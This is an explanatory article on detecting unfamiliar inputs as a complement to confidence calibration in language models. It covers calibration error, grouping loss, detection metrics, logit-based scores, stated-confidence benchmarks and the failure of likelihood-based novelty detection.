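# Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a complement to confidence calibration in language models

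## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different distribution than the data that counts as familiar. Work on language models often pairs it with confidence calibration, which adjusts the probability a model gives its answers to match how often those answers are right. The two tasks overlap but are not the same. Developers measure calibration on a particular collection of text, and the result holds for similar text, but users can type anything.

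### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer as it mixes in information from other tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. At the final layer the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

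$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three words and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax function exponentiates and normalizes the logits to give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising the first logit from 4 to 5 increases its probability to 94%, so a modest change inside the network can change the reported probability substantially. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, traced many confident mistakes to this exponential. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

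Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to predict tokens well across a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe the pretrained network as a general base that developers adapt to many tasks by fine-tuning and other methods. Much of the research on unfamiliar text uses small models such as RoBERTa (2019), with an added classification layer that turns one hidden state into probabilities for a short list of labels.

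For such a classifier, confidence is the probability of the top label. The choice of measure is less obvious for a model that writes free text. Researchers can use the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, a confidence level it states in words ("I am 90% sure"), or, as a proxy, how well its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times.

### Calibration and its error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

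$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. No finite sample can settle this for every value of $p$, so the usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

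$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, gives the same formula.

A low ECE can hide overconfidence on unfamiliar questions when those questions are rare. If a model answers ten familiar questions at 90% confidence and gets nine right, all ten answers fall into one bin, accuracy and confidence are both 0.9, and ECE is zero. If it also answers ten unfamiliar questions at 90% confidence and gets four right, the gap on those is 0.5. Across all twenty questions, thirteen answers are right, so accuracy is 0.65 and ECE is 0.25. A more realistic mix would have 190 familiar questions, answered with the same 90% accuracy, for every ten unfamiliar ones. Then 175 of 200 answers are right and ECE is 0.025. Most evaluators would pass that model, even though it would still be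 wrong on six in ten unfamiliar questions at 90% confidence.

The difficulty remains after recalibration. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, but they noted that all the methods they compared assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. If a developer recalibrates on the pooled twenty answers, a method that uses only the confidence figure has to map every 90% to 65%. ECE on the pool falls to zero, but the model is now 25 points underconfident on the familiar questions and 25 points overconfident on the unfamiliar ones.

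Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) studied this residue, called grouping loss, in *Beyond Calibration*. If $Q$ is the true chance that a given answer is right and $C$ is the average of $Q$ over all answers with the same confidence, the grouping loss in squared-error form is the mean of $(Q - C)^2$. In the pool of twenty, if each familiar answer has a true chance of 0.9 and each unfamiliar one 0.4, $C$ is 0.65 and the grouping loss is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, both before and after recalibration. They give the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns a group of people a probability of 0.6, which is correct on average, although some of them are certain to have cancer and the rest have a risk of 20%.

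Language models show the same pattern. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used agreement among repeated answers as its confidence. Over the whole sample, the calibration curve was close to the ideal diagonal. But calibration was good for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people, and it was better for people with many links on Wikipedia than for obscure ones. Nationality and link counts are only rough proxies for what the model had seen in training, but the failure matches the arithmetic above.

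Networks' calibration on familiar inputs has changed over the years. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more confident than accurate, while a five-layer network from 1998 was close to calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models were both accurate and well calibrated. Yang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to May 2025, acknowledge this improvement but still report substantial miscalibration, mostly overconfidence. They add that in one large study of models judging their own answers, calibration was worse on out-of-distribution tasks.

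Calibration also differs from ranking, the ability to put right answers above wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. If a model instead reports 99% when right and 98% when wrong, its confidence picks out the errors perfectly even though it is very badly calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was close to the second case. It gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 86%, but a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. Recalibrating by passing all confidences through one increasing function doesn't change the ranking. If the unfamiliar questions in the example get the same 90% confidence as the familiar ones, no function of that number can separate them, so the information needed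 to tell them apart has to come from somewhere else in the model or the text.

### Familiar relative to what

The data that counts as familiar is the reference set, which papers mostly call the in-distribution (ID) data. In most text studies, this is much less than everything the model has trained on, despite the name. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines the ID data in a footnote as the downstream dataset of interest, excluding the pretraining data. When its reference set is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts sorted by topic, a film review is an unfamiliar input even if the pretraining data contained many film reviews.

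A second usage takes the training corpus as its reference. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* that continued work on large models is justified because new tasks and facts keep appearing after the models' knowledge cut-off dates. Choosing a reference set for a general-purpose chatbot is hard because it has no single downstream dataset.

Given a reference set, an input can depart from it in two ways. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which vary with the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not:

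$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s) \quad \text{for every label } y$$

Semantic shift is a change in $\phi_s$. For example, a flight-booking system might receive a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of its labels. Background shift is a change in $\phi_b$ while the labels stay the same, as when a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews receives book reviews. Words like "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" has replaced "movie". Real inputs often shift in both ways at once, and Arora and colleagues classify a dataset by whichever shift dominates.

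Novelty is near or far depending on how much the inputs differ from the reference set. Near novelty means new classes or topics within the same kind of text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) uses the even-numbered topics of 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and the odd-numbered ones as novel. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses CLINC, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system, with 150 supported intents as the reference set and requests in the same style for unsupported actions as the novel inputs. Far novelty means a different kind of text. Uppaal and colleagues, for instance, use newsgroup posts as the reference set and sentences from a machine-translation dataset as the novel inputs.

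Papers use "near" and "far" differently, so readers comparing results have to check how each paper uses them. The 2023 paper on transformation smoothness counts film reviews against Yelp reviews of businesses as near, because only the background shifts. Uppaal and colleagues put a pair of film-review datasets under "out-of-domain", alongside their far pairs. The choice of dataset pairs has a large effect on detectors' scores.

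### From a score to a detector

A detector combines an unfamiliarity score $u(x)$, which should be higher the less an input $x$ resembles the reference set, with a threshold $\lambda$. It flags $x$ if $u(x) > \lambda$ and otherwise accepts it as familiar. Many papers instead give familiar inputs higher scores, which changes only the signs. The score can come from the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline treats a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input, and later papers still compare their methods with it. The other candidates are likelihoods, likelihood ratios and distances between hidden states.

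The receiver operating characteristic curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one, which is the interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel use. Suppose five familiar inputs score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 14, and four unfamiliar ones score 10, 12, 16 and 18. There are $5 \times 4 = 20$ pairs. The unfamiliar inputs at 10 and 12 each score above four familiar ones, and those at 16 and 18 each score above all five. The unfamiliar input therefore scores higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.90.

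FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, uses a single threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when $\lambda$ is as low as possible while still accepting 95% of familiar inputs. With five familiar inputs, 95% means all five, so $\lambda$ has to be 14. The unfamiliar inputs at 10 and 12 are then accepted, and FPR95 is 50%. This high rate is due to one unusual familiar text, the one at 14. If there had been twenty familiar inputs with nineteen at 8 or below, $\lambda$ could have been 8 and FPR95 would have been zero.

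A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still let through many unfamiliar inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reported an image classifier on which the confidence baseline had an AUROC of 95.3% but let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar images at that threshold. Their own method improved these figures to 99.1% and 4.3%.

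Papers also disagree about which error to count. Liang and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat familiar inputs as the positive class, and FPR95 follows that convention here. Arora and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so they require the detector to flag 95% of them and report the share of familiar inputs it also flags. On the nine scores above, flagging all four unfamiliar inputs puts $\lambda$ just below 10 and also flags one of the five familiar inputs, which gives an error rate of 20%, compared with 50% under the other convention. AUROC is the same under both.

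If the four unfamiliar inputs instead score 1, 3, 5 and 10 against the same familiar ones, they exceed zero, one, two and four familiar scores respectively. That is seven of the twenty pairs, so the AUROC is 0.35. FPR95 is 100%. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks backwards, rating novel text as more familiar than the reference set. Reversing the score's sign would give 0.65, but that helps only someone who knows in advance that every novel input will be of this kind.

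A model can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and used the model's confidence to detect inputs from SNLI, a different dataset for the same sort of judgement. The AUROC was 45.1%, below the 50% expected by chance, because confidence tended to be higher on SNLI. The higher confidence was warranted, since the model's accuracy was 82.0% on SNLI and 75.1% on RTE.

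Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% flags 50 of them, along with 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495. About one flag in eleven is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC is a poor guide when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also reported precision-based figures.

### Four cases

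Familiarity and confidence are separate properties of an input and the model's answer to it, so four combinations are possible.

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Usually right, if calibration holds on the reference set. Neither check flags the errors that remain. | Low confidence is already a reason to check or abstain. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | **If wrong: the case a detector is there to catch.** If right: a flag costs a good answer. | Low confidence is already a reason to check or abstain, and a flag adds little. |

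Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished predicting whether an answer is wrong from predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution, while the table combines the two problems. A detector of unfamiliar inputs solves the second problem, but it helps with the first only to the extent that errors are concentrated in the table's lower left cell.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not catch every error. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that, when asked which team Messi plays for, may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question's wording is ordinary, so a score computed from it cannot reveal the error, which belongs in the upper left cell.

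The proportion of right to wrong answers in the lower left cell varies greatly between datasets. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a classifier fine-tuned on short film reviews was 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews and 93.8% accurate on its own test set. A detector based on how predictable the text is separated the two sources almost perfectly (AUROC 98.7%), but rejecting the inputs it flagged would have discarded answers as good as those kept. A classifier fine-tuned on SNLI fell from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on RTE, where the same kind of detector (AUROC 94.6%) would have flagged inputs that the classifier did handle less well. Testing whether flags catch errors in general requires experiments that score the answers as well as the inputs.

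In the twenty-answer example, a confidence threshold cannot separate the answers, since they all have 90% confidence. Withholding the ten answers to inputs that a perfect detector flags as unfamiliar would remove six of the seven errors but also four right answers, and the remaining ten would be 90% accurate. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

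## The view that a model's own confidence is enough

Building a detector of unfamiliar inputs requires choosing a reference set, fitting a score to it and, for many methods, reading hidden states that companies selling access to a model rarely expose. Relying on the model's own confidence avoids all of this, because the model already computes its output probabilities in the same pass that produces the answer.

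Confidence also has the advantage of concerning the answer rather than the input. In the earlier Yelp example, a novelty score would flag nearly all the reviews even though the film-review classifier handles them well. A low probability on the chosen label is more direct evidence that the label may be wrong, and it can reveal errors on familiar inputs, which even a perfect novelty detector would miss.

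### Four scores from one set of logits

Researchers compute several scores from a classifier's final layer. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ with softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the four most common are

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k, \qquad \text{MaxLogit} = \max_k z_k,$$

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

MSP, the maximum softmax probability, is the confidence Hendrycks and Gimpel used. $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ options are equally likely. $E$ is the energy score with temperature 1. An input counts as more unfamiliar when its MSP or maximum logit is lower, or when its entropy or energy is higher. The table gives the four scores for the logits 4, 2 and 1 used earlier and for two variations.

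| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 0.52 | 4 | −4.17 |
| 1, −1, −2 | 84% | 0.52 | 1 | −1.17 |
| 4, 3.9, 1 | 51% | 0.79 | 4 | −4.67 |

Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The maximum logit and the energy do change. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned this into an argument against MSP. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

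$$\ln \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k + E,$$

which for the first row is $4 - 4.17 = -0.17$, and $e^{-0.17}$ is 0.84. On familiar inputs the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In their example, an image classifier gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and an unfamiliar one 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) repeats the derivation for classifiers of requests to a dialogue system and calls it a proof that energy is the better score. The identity shows where the two scores differ, but which one ranks inputs better is an empirical question. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% by switching to energy. AUROC barely moved, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and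 on two of the six sets MSP had the higher AUROC.

In the third set of logits, the top two options are almost tied, so MSP falls to 51%, but the maximum logit is still 4. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that familiar images often get low confidence in this way when a classifier has hundreds of similar classes, because the exact class is hard to settle. With 365 kinds of scene as the classes, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 85.8%, compared with 76.0% for MSP. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the gap was 0.14 points.

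The maximum logit and the energy also fit the argument for using a model's outputs alone, although they aren't strictly confidence because neither is a probability that the answer is right. A user needs the logits to compute them, since they can't be recovered from the probabilities alone.

### Why confidence can be near 1 when no option fits

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the listed options, which amounts to assuming that one of those options is right. The top probability can be written as

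$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)}}.$$

Suppose the flight-booking system has three labels, for booking, cancelling and changing a seat, and receives the request for meal vouchers. If the logits are 1, −4 and −5, the evidence for booking is weak, but the evidence for the other labels is weaker still, so the confidence is 99%. An ordinary booking request with logits of 9, 4 and 3 would get the same confidence, but its energy would be different.

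Energy does not always help, though. Each logit is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so an input that doubles the hidden state's length without changing its direction doubles every gap between logits. With two options, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. This can happen even if the input resembles nothing in the training data. If the top logit is positive, it also rises, which lowers the energy, so all four scores move towards "familiar".

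*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that confidence can be high far from the training data in low-dimensional examples, yet it scores between 75% and 99% at detecting unfamiliar images in common benchmarks. The paper attributes this to implicit biases in deeper networks trained on complex tasks, which encourage higher uncertainty away from the training data. The benchmarks did not include images designed to fool the network.

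### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline needs no training beyond the classifier's own. They recorded the MSP for each test input and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Besides the digit classifier described earlier, they tested it on photographs, text and speech. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier got 5% of test images wrong, MSP ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and where the classifier got 21% wrong, the AUROC was 87%. For separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 96% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100.

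The text classifiers were tiny by present standards. The sentiment classifier was a linear model over averaged 50-dimensional word vectors, trained on 25,000 IMDB film reviews. MSP detected its errors with an AUROC of only 82%, but distinguished IMDB reviews from product reviews and from professional critics' snippets with AUROCs of 95% and 94%. For topic classification, some topics were held out of training and used as the novel inputs.

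| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% |
| 6 Reuters news subjects | 2 other subjects | 92% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 95% |
| Newspaper text, for tagging parts of speech | Tweets | 80% |
| Newspaper text, for tagging parts of speech | Weblogs | 61% |

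Weblogs were the hardest case, with the tagger's confidence averaging 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the blogs were unusually close in style to the newspaper text. Someone who thinks confidence is enough would want to know the tagger's accuracy on the blogs before calling this a failure.

In their speech experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognise speech sounds, then added background noise to the test audio, which raised its error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Averaged over the noises and a set of Chinese recordings, MSP detected the altered inputs with an AUROC of 80%. An extra module, which learned to reconstruct the input and was then trained to spot artificially noised examples, reached 97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel took this as evidence that their baseline could be beaten. Someone who only wants to catch errors could argue that flagging the noisy audio would have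 been of little use, since the noise barely changed how often the network was wrong.

### Why the simple scores have stayed competitive

Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was "nontrivial to surpass", partly because some improvements build on the same signal. For example, Liang and colleagues' method widens the gap in softmax scores between familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network.

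Studies that measure errors directly provide the stronger evidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared scoring methods for image classifiers by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. It tested them on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baseline on all of these. The baseline, with or without averaging over several randomised passes, was best or close to best on everything except new classes.

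Medical images gave similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence across its datasets. It also warned that a score's results on OOD detection or calibration do not reliably predict how well it finds misclassified images. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) extended the finding to more realistic kinds of shift, but rates of undetected errors remained substantial in three of its four tasks, too high for high-stakes use. These benchmarks therefore support the claim that softmax confidence is hard to beat, but not that it is good enough. They also test image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a chatbot's output is open-ended.

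### Confidence in generated text

A model that writes free text has no single top label. Its counterpart to the MSP is the probability of the whole answer. If the answer $y$ to a question $x$ has $T$ tokens, the sequence probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and the answer's perplexity is $p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$, which removes most of the penalty for length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the inverse of perplexity as a confidence between 0 and 1. In these formulas the question serves only as context. The perplexity of the question itself is a different quantity, and it measures how predictable the input is.

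Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its sequence probability is 36% and its inverse perplexity is 0.71. If the model then adds three formulaic tokens at 0.95 each, the sequence probability falls to 31% and the inverse perplexity rises to 0.82, although the answer is just as likely to be true as before. Both scores measure how predictable the wording is, which only partly tracks correctness. A correct answer that could be phrased five ways may have a low probability in each phrasing.

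Alternatively, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "high" or "very low". A user can also ask whether a proposed answer is true and take the probability of the token "true" as the score. This score, P(True), requires token probabilities, while stated confidence requires only the model's text. Stated confidence is therefore the easiest score to obtain and the only one available for many commercial models.

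These single-pass scores are mediocre at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), sequence probability had an AUROC of 67.6%, the average entropy of the answer's tokens 69.4% and perplexity 71.0%. Stated probabilities scored 57.7% and 54.7% in two of the paper's tests. Calibration was worse, with an ECE of 52 points for sequence probability and 74 for perplexity. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) acknowledges that earlier probability scores perform only moderately well, but argues that token probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones without a model trained on hidden states or a separate judge of meaning. Its own method reads the top probabilities of several sampled answers, so it needs more than one pass.

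Some of the miscalibration comes from training models to converse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using the probability of each answer letter as the confidence. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat raised ECE by another 2.7 points. For the smallest Qwen3 model tested, ECE rose from 4 points to 24.

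They then showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how confident it was. Measured with P(True), models were 15.8 points more confident on average when the answer appeared as their own. With verbal phrases, the gap was 26.8 points. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without further training, which supports the idea that developers can repair confidence from the outside.

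### Stated confidence in 2025 and 2026

Studies of recent models reach very different results depending on the questions they use. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) tested twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams. Each model answered every question under three prompts, for a total of 270,900 responses, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Answers in the highest confidence bands were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as stated confidence dropped. If this held for all kinds of questions, a threshold on stated confidence would be a good way to filter out unreliable answers.

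The exams were public, some for decades, and Godoy acknowledges that the models may have seen them in training, so the accuracies are upper bounds for new material. Godoy's result is most relevant to the familiar column of the four-case table.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 new questions and kept them private. A quarter of them were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date. The others covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic and the recall of specific words from famous books. Fifteen models each answered the set three times, with four options per question and a stated probability. The study scored them with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives

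$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that gives 100% confidence on every question and is wrong on 37% of them. The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so a high score doesn't reflect overconfidence alone, though the study found Flash-Lite severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions.

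The unknowable questions provide the best evidence that a model's own confidence is enough. Models tended to give 25% confidence on them, and even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident. When a question's wording makes it clear that the knowledge is missing, a model's stated confidence can reflect that it is guessing.

Confidence is harder to calibrate on questions that look answerable. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 short factual questions in eleven languages about local customs, history, idioms and symbols. The prompt asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told them to watch for gaps in their knowledge. When they reported over 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.1 points, for GPT-5.2 on its high setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate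 model in the study, had an ECE of 39.1, and Qwen3-Next had 68.2.

These numbers are probably worse than they would be in ordinary use. Question writers could try their questions on commercial models before submitting them, and reviewers rechecked any question that three test models answered correctly too often. Selecting for questions that models get wrong lowers accuracy at every level of confidence. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test but far from calibrated here, so a good result on one set of questions does not guarantee a good result on another.

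How often the models abstained was another output signal, and it varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer on 38.8% of the MSQA runs and a wrong answer on 21.7%, while GPT-5.5 abstained on 1.7% and was wrong on 43.2%.

Small models can fail on much more ordinary questions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model of about three billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. On trivia and exam questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8% and its ECE was 70.1 points. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 47.1%, about what a constant confidence would give. They also asked 110 questions built on false premises, such as questions about the properties of something that doesn't exist. The model answered 69% of them with high confidence, while three other small models did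 so on 7% to 26%.

Pandey and colleagues looked for other signals that take little compute. A classifier using fifteen features visible to users, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 55%. Response length was the best single-pass score, at 68% on arithmetic word problems, but it was no better than chance on trivia. Agreement among five sampled answers reached 75% on trivia and 79% on the word problems. They could not test token probabilities because Apple's interface does not expose them.

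### Concessions and replies

A model's own confidence is not enough when an input belongs to a new class. A closed list of labels then has no correct option, and in the 2022 image benchmark other methods beat the softmax baseline on such inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that, with ambiguous data, softmax entropy took arbitrary values for unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuned text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another make confident errors on new datasets, and the perplexity of an answer predicts its quality less well when the input differs from the training data.

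Defenders of this view can reply that a model's outputs provide more than one measure of confidence. Even when the stated percentage stays near 99%, agreement among sampled answers can vary. Pandey and colleagues used this agreement to cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions the system still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The method required several passes per question and led to more abstentions, so defenders who rely on it can still claim that outputs are enough, but not that one pass is.

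Another reply is that an unfamiliarity score might have missed the MSQA questions. If the score measures unusual wording, a question in fluent Thai about a funeral custom may not score as unusual, even if the answer was not in the model's training data. Before MSQA counts in favour of unfamiliarity scores, someone has to show that such a score would have flagged those questions, and say what reference set it would have used.

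The hardest objection to this view is the twenty-question example, where familiar and unfamiliar questions got the same confidence. In MSQA and the Apple audit, models came close to giving both kinds of question the same stated confidence. It is less clear whether their token probabilities would have separated the two better, because providers often restrict access to those probabilities and both studies relied mainly on what the models wrote. Researchers could find out for the open-weight models in MSQA, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, by recording token probabilities on the same 1,064 questions.

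## The view that likelihood measures familiarity, and how it fails

Likelihood describes an input, whereas confidence describes an answer, so a system can compute likelihood before it answers, and the score doesn't depend on the model showing any doubt. In a 1994 paper on novelty detection, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a probability density to the familiar data and flagging any input in a low-density region.

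### Bishop's argument

A film-review classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the text, but it has no sound basis for this estimate on kinds of text it rarely or never saw in training. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a remedy, which is to train another model to estimate $p(x)$, the density of the inputs, and refuse to predict when $p(x)$ is too low. If a user pastes a tax form into the film-review system, the classifier may still report 99% for "positive", but the form should have a tiny density under a model of film reviews.

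Maximum-likelihood training, the usual way to fit a density model, seems to guarantee that likelihood measures familiarity. It chooses the parameters that give the training examples the highest average log-density. Because a density must integrate to one, any probability mass the model adds around the training examples must come from elsewhere.

Bishop's rule can also be justified by the theory of statistical tests. If a developer knew the distribution $p_{\text{out}}$ that unfamiliar inputs come from, the best test would be a threshold on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that a threshold on $p_{\text{in}}$ alone amounts to assuming that $p_{\text{out}}$ is uniform, because the numerator is then the same for every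 input. But a uniform distribution over strings of characters produces almost nothing but gibberish, while the unfamiliar inputs people type are mostly ordinary sentences about other topics.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the proposal on images, mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns an image into a vector of the same size and computes an exact density for the image. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and used it to score house numbers (SVHN). They trained another on Fashion-MNIST (grey images of clothing) and used it to score handwritten digits (MNIST). The scores are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

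| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value makes the house numbers' density higher by a factor of around $2^{3300}$. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so outliers did not cause the gap. A variational autoencoder failed in the same way, as did PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts tokens. Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than their own data.

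The failure occurred in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, which scored 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the flow, whose log-density is a sum of two terms:

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(f(x)) + \ln \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

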